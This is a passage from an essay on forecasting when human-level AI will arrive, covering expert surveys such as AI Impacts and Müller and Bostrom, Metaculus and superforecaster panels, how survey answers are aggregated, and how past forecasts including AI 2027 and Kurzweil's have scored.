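In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) questions the 80% figure rather than the doubling. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also give its researchers more compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has good reason to do this, because their extra ideas would otherwise wait to be tested. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula and concludes that AI caused less than half of the acceleration.

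As the last column of the table above shows, doubling the pace takes 3.2 times as much labour, instead of eight times, if research compute rises as fast as labour. On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55% of the faster software progress, before subtracting anything for newly hired staff. An AI share of one half would give an AI-driven acceleration of 2^0.5, or 1.4, instead of 1.7. The AI Futures Project would then have much less reason to abandon its August forecast. A defender of the Project could reply that AI still triggered the extra spending on compute, but chips are scarce, so a company cannot keep increasing its research compute as easily as it can copy an AI researcher.

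The forecast for 2027 also depends on research taste, which nobody has measured well. In the median run that matches the 1.7-fold pace, AI had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. METR's November tests suggest it did not, because designing a useful evaluation takes this kind of judgment and every AI design failed. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at choosing promising directions, and they credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas jointly with the company's coding agent, and one doubted that the human advantage would last.

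These observations come from public models and from a different company, so they do not show that Anthropic's unreleased models lack taste. If those models lack it, faster coding can still speed up progress for a while, but people will have to keep choosing the experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, a further tenfold increase in labour with no extra research compute raises the pace of software progress only 3.5-fold. If the models lack taste now, AI would have to acquire this ability, which current tests barely measure, in about a year to become a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027.

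## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

AI researchers as a group expect human-level AI later than forecasters who extrapolate measured capability do. In a survey from December 2024, their combined answers put an even chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2042, about 15 years after the dates the AI Futures Project now favours. Researchers can allow for obstacles that don't show up in trends, such as the difficulty of physical work. But a change in who answers, how the question is worded or how the organisers combine the answers can move the combined date by a decade or more.

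### Müller and Bostrom's poll

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to name the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They also asked how likely superintelligence was to follow within 30 years.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years |
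|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% |

The overall median of 2040 matches the median among people from the conferences on general intelligence, who supplied 42% of the replies. The other groups' medians are eight to ten years later. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that researchers from these conferences may be predisposed to expect an early date, and that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts.

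Müller and Bostrom left answers of "never" out of their medians. Only 4% of respondents chose "never" for the 50% level, but 16.5% chose it for the 90% level, where the published median is 2075. Counting "never" as later than any year would move the 90% median to about the 60th percentile of the remaining answers, which is after 2075.

Other polls of the period gave very different results, largely because their respondents were different. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 123 people estimated when machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". In 2009, 21 people at a conference on general intelligence gave AI an even chance of doing Nobel-level research by 2045.

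### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times with nearly the same questions. It invites everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading venues. These were two machine-learning conferences at first, and six conferences and journals from 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation describes the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong views about AI risk are not especially likely to reply. Respondents receive about $50.

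| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of every occupation being automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The response rate has fallen as the surveys have grown. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports 21% for the 2016 survey, and AI Impacts gives 15% for 2023. The latest survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, did not appear until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (10%), then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

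In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell by 27 years between 2016 and 2024, from 45 years to 18, although only eight years had passed. These results do not fit Müller and Bostrom's remark that predictions of human-level AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when someone asks.

Most of that change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the date moved up by 13 years. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which came out between the two surveys. AI Impacts also widened its pool of respondents in 2023, which may have contributed, although the answers about extinction risk stayed much the same.

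A separate survey in 2019 suggests that shifts of this size can also be noise. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that, among people surveyed in both 2016 and 2019, the combined date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. Yet the 2019 respondents expected many narrower achievements sooner than researchers had in 2016. For example, they gave an even chance of an AI writing a New York Times bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in 2016. It is hard to see what could have brought the narrower achievements so much closer while delaying high-level machine intelligence so much.

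### From individual answers to one curve

No respondent supplies a full timeline. Half of them name the years by which a milestone will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others give the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years (or 50 years, for the automation of all occupations). Grace and her colleagues turn these answers into a single curve in three steps:

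1. They fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers. This gives everyone a probability for every year.
2. For each year, they take the mean of all these probabilities.
3. They read off the year in which the mean reaches 50%.

Adamczewski checked how much these choices matter in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three of a respondent's answers exactly, and more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But using curves that matched every answer exactly hardly changed the combined result.

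The choice between mean and median matters more. If three researchers give probabilities of 2%, 10% and 90% that human-level AI will arrive by a given year, the mean is 34% and the median is 10%. A confident minority pulls the mean above the median in the early years of the forecast, and a sceptical minority pulls it below in the later years, so a curve based on medians starts lower and rises more steeply than one based on means.

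Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be worse, because a few enormous answers greatly raise the mean. Among respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of automating every occupation, the median wait was 70 years and the mean was 784,000 years.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
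| Every occupation, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year in the second row differs slightly from the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published. Adamczewski prefers the pooled curve in the last row, mainly because it gives a single headline result, but he has very little confidence that the median is a better choice than the mean. The same survey answers can therefore support a date of 2047, 2073 or 2116.

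The curves also become very flat after their midpoints. In the first row, the probability takes 16 years to rise from 20% to 50%, then another 63 years to reach 80%, at about two years per percentage point. A small change in average opinion can therefore move the median date by many years.

Individual researchers disagree far more than a single curve shows. The middle half of Adamczewski's pooled answers for the chance of full automation by 2048 ranges from 1% to 60%.

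### How the wording moves the date

AI Impacts assigns the versions of its questions at random, so differences between the answers come from the wording, not the respondents. In 2023, respondents asked when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task gave a median answer of 20 years, or 2043. Those asked for the probability by a given date put the chance within 20 years at only 30%, and their median answer reached 50% at 40 years, or 2063.

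Asking about occupations instead of tasks has a larger effect. Across the four surveys, the combined forecasts for automating every occupation have been 56 to 104 years later than those for automating every task, even though machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Both questions tell respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

Two differences between the questions may explain some of this. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations also comes after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and respondents who have just considered surgery may think harder about the most difficult cases. If so, the later date is the more careful estimate. But respondents may also find it hard, despite the instructions, to separate the automation of a whole occupation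 from the laws and customs that would delay it. In that case, they are answering a different question from the one asked. The survey results don't show which explanation is right.

Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven reported a date for human-level performance. Six of the seven gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the later date for occupations.

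These effects suggest that many respondents have no settled forecast and produce one when asked. Adamczewski notes that one could reasonably call expert opinion "undefined or unstable".

### Who answers, and whether they can forecast

AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at selected venues. The companies with the most capable models now publish less at those venues, so their researchers are probably underrepresented, as Portfolio reports. This may make the combined date later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier laboratories. Including more laboratory staff would add information, because they have seen unreleased models, but it would also add bias, because they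 chose to work there and may profit from the belief that AI is about to transform the world.

Bias from who replies probably matters less. According to AI Impacts, researchers who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were 84% as likely as average to reply to the 2023 survey, and they expected high-level machine intelligence earlier. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the combined forecast slightly earlier.

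A larger problem is that knowing how to build AI systems does not make someone good at predicting when they will reach a distant milestone. A researcher who spends years improving image classifiers gets quick feedback on the classifiers but almost none on forecasts for 2050. Grace accepts that the answers are not highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. She argues that the surveys are still worth running because governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than a decision-maker's unstated guess. That is a good reason to run the surveys, but not to quote their medians to the year.

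### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute addresses part of this problem by asking AI experts and superforecasters the same questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026 about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

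The condition makes these dates earlier than unconditional medians would be. An expert who gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 if it arrives before 2100, gives only a 40% chance overall of AGI by 2050. Quoting the 2050 date without the condition therefore overstates how likely the expert thinks AGI is by then. The overall probability reaches 50% some years later, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%.

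The panel's experts also disagree widely among themselves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites their answers on whether AI will solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. According to Portfolio, the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, while the public expects less progress than the experts do on most questions.

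### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast, and each question has written rules for deciding the outcome. Its question about the first general AI system requires a single system to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, answer exam questions on many subjects, solve programming problems, and pass a two-hour Turing test involving text, images and sound. In July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters gave a median date of October 2032. A question about "weakly general AI", which has easier tests and doesn't require a robot, had a median of August 2028.

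The main date on Metaculus has moved much further than any survey's. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) report in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that it moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026. Metaculus forecasters can revise their answers at any time, so the median can shift within days of a new model's release, whereas AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its latest survey results.

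Precise rules make the forecast easier to settle, but they also move it further from the milestone people care about. A system might pass all four tests and still be unable to run a laboratory or manage a company. One that could do most office jobs might not count, because nobody had connected it to a robot for the model car test. The Forecasting Research Institute's question is closer to the milestone, but it relies on the panel's opinion about whether AI has reached it.

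### Surveys and trend models side by side

| Method | Milestone | Date made | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Every occupation automatable | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | April to May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | April to May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
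| Davidson's compute model | Transformative AI | 2023 | 2043 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Müller and Bostrom | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2012 to 2013 | 2040 |
| Cotra's biological anchors, updated | Transformative AI | August 2022 | 2040 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland | Automated coder | August 2026 | January 2030 |
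| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | Automated coder | August 2026 | November 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Better than the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | November 2026 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

**Definitions** account for some of the differences between forecasts. An automated coder only has to do one kind of work, while the AI Impacts questions cover all kinds, and the last few tasks may take a long time. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought that AI could already automate 21.5% of the tasks people are paid to do, and gave an even chance that it could automate 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50. The median respondent therefore expected the rise from 90% to 99% to take as long as the rise from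 21.5% to 90%. A milestone that requires AI to do every task is stricter than either threshold.

Looser definitions of AGI produce earlier forecasts. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a Cybernews online poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. 22% said that AGI already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. The sample is small, so these percentages are rough, but hardly anyone could say that AGI already exists if the definition required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

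**Physical tasks** explain less of the disagreement between forecasts than one might expect. Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that the survey's definition covers all tasks, including physical ones, so a machine also has to outperform plumbers and nurses. That should make the date later than for purely cognitive work. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a later date than the AI Impacts respondents, even though the Institute leaves out mainly physical occupations and its experts answered more than a year later, after seeing better models. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups contain different people and the Institute set a high standard for each occupation. But robotics can't be the main reason the Institute's panel disagrees with the AI Futures Project, whose final milestone is also cognitive.

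Forecasts also differ in the **conditions** they assume. The AI Futures Project assumes that companies move as fast as they can, and AI Impacts tells respondents to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. Forecasters on Metaculus have to allow for wars, regulation and voluntary pauses, because only actual events settle their question. If there is a 10% chance of a disruption that prevents human-level AI indefinitely, an overall probability of 50% requires about 56% in the undisrupted case. At two years per percentage point on the 2023 curve for tasks, the extra six points would delay the median by up to 12 years. The Metaculus date is still earlier than the AI Impacts date, so other differences must outweigh this one.

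The largest remaining difference is how much weight forecasters give to trends continuing. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance that current trends will produce human-level AI by 2030, and spreads the other 70% evenly over the following 70 years, has a median of 2050, the same as the expert panel's. If the 30% rises to 45%, the median becomes 2036, and at 50% it becomes 2030. Comparing only medians can therefore exaggerate disagreement, because two forecasters who agree about what the trends imply can give medians 20 years apart when they differ by 20 percentage points on whether the trends will last.

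### Whether surveys are independent evidence

When a survey and a trend model give similar dates, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because survey respondents follow the same AI news as the people who build the models. Respondents' dates moved sharply when language models improved. Combining thousands of answers averages out individuals' random errors but leaves any error that most of them share. If everyone overreacted to ChatGPT, for example, a larger sample would only measure the overreaction more precisely. Respondents can also look up earlier answers, because AI Impacts links to its previous surveys in the invitation.

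Disagreement with the trend models could be more informative, because researchers who know the trends and still expect human-level AI decades later may have good reasons, such as tests that overstate practical ability or obstacles that more compute will not remove. In the Cybernews poll, 52% of respondents thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, which is an objection to the assumption that more of the same inputs will produce it. Some of them still expected AGI soon, though. Since 66% said that AGI exists or will arrive within five years, at least 18% of respondents must have given both answers.

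Other respondents may not have thought much about the subject. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The combined curve gives equal weight to dates from people who weighed the trends and rejected them, which are evidence against extrapolation, and dates from people who never looked at the trends, which provide very little evidence. Interviews like those by Field and colleagues can distinguish the two groups, but only for a few dozen people at a time.

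The December 2024 survey is partly independent of the newest forecasts because its respondents answered before METR had published any time horizons, so they could not have based their dates on that trend. They also could not account for it or for anything else that happened in the 21 months before the results appeared.

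## How the forecasts have scored

Nobody can yet score a forecast that human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, but some older dates have passed, and forecasters have also predicted test scores, revenue and training compute for years that are now over. The dates for human-level AI that have passed were all too early, while forecasts of what AI could do in 2025 and 2026 were mostly too low. The missed dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the forecasts that expect AI soonest are always the first to fail. A forecast of 1990 had clearly failed by 1991, but one that is decades too late can look reasonable for most of a century.

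### Predictions before 2012

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range and the median expert's answer if the source was a survey.

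Both experts and non-experts favoured dates 16 to 25 years ahead, with 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%) in that range. Experts often disagreed with each other by 50 years. Armstrong and Sotala tested a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found little support for it. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and the predicted date fell within five years of it in only 12.

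Armstrong and Sotala conclude that expertise adds nothing to such predictions, mainly because nobody gets feedback on them. The explanation is convincing, but the data are thin. With only 62 predictions in one group and 33 in the other, chance could easily hide a real difference of ten percentage points. They also found the same pattern of waits in 15 predictions that had already failed, but these come from the same database, so some resemblance is unsurprising.

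The database also over-represents people who chose to publish a date. A survey by Donald Michie in the 1970s covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980. It suggests that most computer scientists then did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and it had not arrived by then. But Armstrong's procedure counts a whole survey as one prediction, the same as a single journalist's guess.

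The habit of predicting AI in about 20 years is a reason to distrust such predictions, but it doesn't make all of them wrong. A forecaster with this habit in 2012 would have named a year between 2028 and 2037, the same range as several current forecasts.

### Shakirov, Vinge and Kurzweil

In 2016, Shakirov extrapolated the progress of neural networks from 2011 to 2015 and estimated that AGI could arrive between 2021 and 2026. Turchin describes the forecast and checked part of it in 2021. Shakirov used the top-5 error on ImageNet, the share of images for which a program's five best guesses are all wrong. This error had fallen from 25% to 3.8%. Shakirov described it as halving every year, but a 6.6-fold fall over four years means halving about every 18 months.

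In Turchin's own figures, the error fell from 7.8% in 2015 to 1.2% in 2020 and did not improve in 2021. He judged that the trend of yearly halving had "generally continued". That is generous, because yearly halving would have brought the error down to 0.24% by 2020. Between 2015 and 2020, it halved about every 22 months.

The slower trend matters little, because the forecast's main problem was its threshold. According to Turchin, programs had surpassed humans at labelling these images but still had nothing like general intelligence. In 2017, Shakirov gave a 70% chance that AGI would arrive before 2027. With only weeks left, that prediction looks likely to fail, although a well-calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions should fail three times in ten.

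Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Fisher and Severini explain that he expected it to come from steadily accelerating technology, machines that improve machines, and competition to be first. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, but anyone who thought AI was difficult would have agreed. His later limit, 2030, is still four years away.

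Ray Kurzweil's forecasts are easier to check because he made many intermediate predictions. *The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous Artificial Intelligence Predictions*, by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, examines the predictions in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as one of five case studies. The paper's general lessons are that experts are overconfident and that models do better than expert judgment.

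That book's prediction that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by 2019 clearly failed. At H100 prices, $1,000 buys only about 1/600 of the speed he had in mind. If the computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35 each year, closing that gap will take 21 years from 2022, until about 2043. Using gaming cards would shorten the delay but not eliminate it.

Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI is close to some of today's forecasts. If it proves right, his reasoning will still have been partly wrong, because he expected the computing power to come from $1,000 machines and it came from huge data centres.

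### How closely events have followed AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a path to superintelligence with enough numbers for readers to check it along the way. They have since graded it themselves in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), which expresses each result as a percentage of the scenario's pace, so 50% means that events moved half as fast as in the scenario.

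The overall pace for 2025 was about 65%. The individual results varied a great deal:

- **Coding tests.** The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, which is less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
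- **Valuation.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion by October 2025. In the scenario, the leading companies reached that value in June.
- **Time horizon.** METR's 80% horizon grew at 104% of the pace in one version of the Project's model, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph that the authors had originally published. That graph contained an error.

The overall score depends on how one averages these results. The authors averaged within categories first, because seven of their 15 predictions concerned compute. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Giving compute less weight is sensible, since most of the uncertainty in AI timelines is about what a given amount of compute can do.

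The authors then used the pace to adjust their dates. In the scenario, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication in April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this range becomes 32 to 51 months, or December 2027 to July 2029. This simple adjustment assumes that the pace will stay constant.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, but it had also removed some old predictions. The removed predictions included the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which contained one of the clearest misses, and compute predictions from late 2025, when compute had been mostly on pace. The removals could therefore have raised or lowered the average.

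The largest error in August was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey the authors used. They also counted the section on China as a miss, because the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects, which it does in the scenario. However, the technical gap between Chinese and American models was about seven months, close to the predicted six.

AI's effect on AI research, which nobody can measure directly, has been the hardest result to grade. A co-author explained in a discussion on Second Thoughts that its early score of 17% was low mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario came out. By November, METR's investigation of Anthropic had led Lifland and colleagues to put this measure five months ahead of the scenario. It had gone from one of the scenario's weakest predictions to one of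 its strongest within nine months, largely because of new estimates.

The time horizon may fall behind the forecast in 2026. The version of the model that matched events well in 2025 gives an 80% horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. The actual figure passed three hours in April, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. It would have to double about every six weeks to reach 120 hours by December. Naam finds that AI falls even further behind the scenario on OpenAI's real research tasks.

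The forecasters called 2027 their single most likely year, but their medians were later. A pace below 100% of the scenario's therefore doesn't mean that they were too optimistic overall. For example, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. If AI reaches that level in 2028, it will have done so later than in the scenario but two years before his median.

### Experts and superforecasters

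The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included 89 experts as well as superforecasters. Both groups could revise their answers until 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had answers. Language models had scored much higher than either group expected on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam-style questions) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The superforecasters underestimated the progress more than the experts did.

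Predicting modest changes from the present works well for world events, which usually change slowly, but badly for a quantity that doubles every few months. This is why the superforecasters did poorly when they predicted spending on training runs.

Forecasts were too low on some measures, though, and too high on others. An analysis on Open Philanthropy's website found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute and in the number of AI publications, and to a lesser extent economic indicators. This suggests they expected too little ability from a given amount of compute. Cotra made a similar error when she underestimated algorithmic progress.

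A survey about AI progress in 2025 also produced mixed results. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* with one from the AI Futures Project.

| Test | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
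| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 81% |

One forecast was almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The same respondents expected AI companies to earn about half of what the companies actually earned.

### Todd's review of 18 months

Benjamin Todd's review of forecasts, including his own, covers March 2025 to October 2026. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. In his view, only the leaders of AI companies overestimated progress, by a small amount.

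| Question | Forecast | Result in Todd's review |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
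| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Some of these results are easy to confirm. Epoch's figure for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 agrees with Todd's, and Josh You and Lynette Bye's revenue estimate of $105 billion for August 2026 fits his $100 billion for July. The time horizon is less certain, because METR distrusts its measurements for the longest horizons and because three hours is twice the rough estimate of 1.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

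Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts were too low. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points instead of on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects the same number of points every year will soon forecast scores that are too low.

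Todd's claim that "almost everyone" was too slow is stronger than the evidence supports. Respondents to the survey in the earlier table predicted 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. In August 2025, Todd forecast 32% for a year later. So the earlier respondents were much closer than he was, assuming both surveys used the same version of the test. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were lower than both those respondents and AI 2027 predicted.

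The largest surprises also came on questions about mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Kinniment and colleagues found that models have done worse at tasks that require judgment, but nobody has a long series of forecasts about those tasks. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Cautious forecasters would have looked better in a review with more questions about the economy and fewer about mathematics.

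The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and doing so could take years, but Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Even if the claimed proof fails, 2054 now looks far too late.

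Forecasts can also score badly for being too early. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, includes Aidan McLau's 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, which none did. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. McLau scores 0.6², or 0.36. If the proof holds, Todd scores (1 − 0.07)², or 0.86, and a 50% forecast on either question would have beaten both of them with a score of 0.25.

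Todd's verdict on company leaders is the hardest to check. Unlike superforecasters, who gave numbers for fixed questions, leaders mostly make loose statements in interviews, so the result depends on which statements a reviewer picks. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which the same collection marks as mostly false.

Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders promise in six months takes six to 18 months. A threefold delay is tolerable over six months, but it could turn two years into six. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 will be a better test, because it has a specific date and concerns something close to human-level AI. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put its chance of coming true at about 6%.

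### Judging a forecaster by the record

Suppose that the events of the past 18 months had a 60% chance of happening under one view of AI and a 20% chance under a slower view. Someone who had found both views equally plausible should now give the faster one 75%, a real but moderate increase from 50%. Five benchmark results should not be counted as five separate pieces of evidence, because they are not independent. Better reinforcement learning, for example, can raise scores in mathematics and programming together. If each result were three times as likely under the faster view, treating them as independent would wrongly raise the odds to 243 to 1.

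Forecasters also deserve credit only for what they got right. Two people can agree about every benchmark and training run up to 2026 and still expect human-level AI decades apart, because they disagree about the threshold. Shakirov's case shows that a benchmark can settle little about AGI, since programs became better than people at the task he was tracking and AGI did not follow.

A record over a short period also depends heavily on when that period ends. The AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, when AI was progressing more slowly than in their scenario, and earlier again in 2026. In November, Lifland said his median for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027, as Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Well-informed people outside the Project also underestimated progress that year. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had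 expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, compared with the 1.7 times that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's report. During a period of fast progress, the forecasters who expected the most will score best, whether they understood the causes or always expect a lot, and a slowdown in 2027 would improve the scores of those who expected less.

Successful forecasts are also easier to find than failed ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recommends the scenario partly because Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* got a great deal right. The essay also got some things wrong. It expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but this happened in 2022. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he expected, and the predicted wave of AI propaganda did not arrive. The essay is still impressive, but it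 became famous because it did well, and Scott Alexander, who wrote the recommendation, also co-wrote AI 2027. Armstrong and Sotala mention a 2011 prediction that AI would be replacing scientists within a decade, which few people now quote. A fair comparison requires someone to collect everyone's forecasts before the results are known, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its panels.
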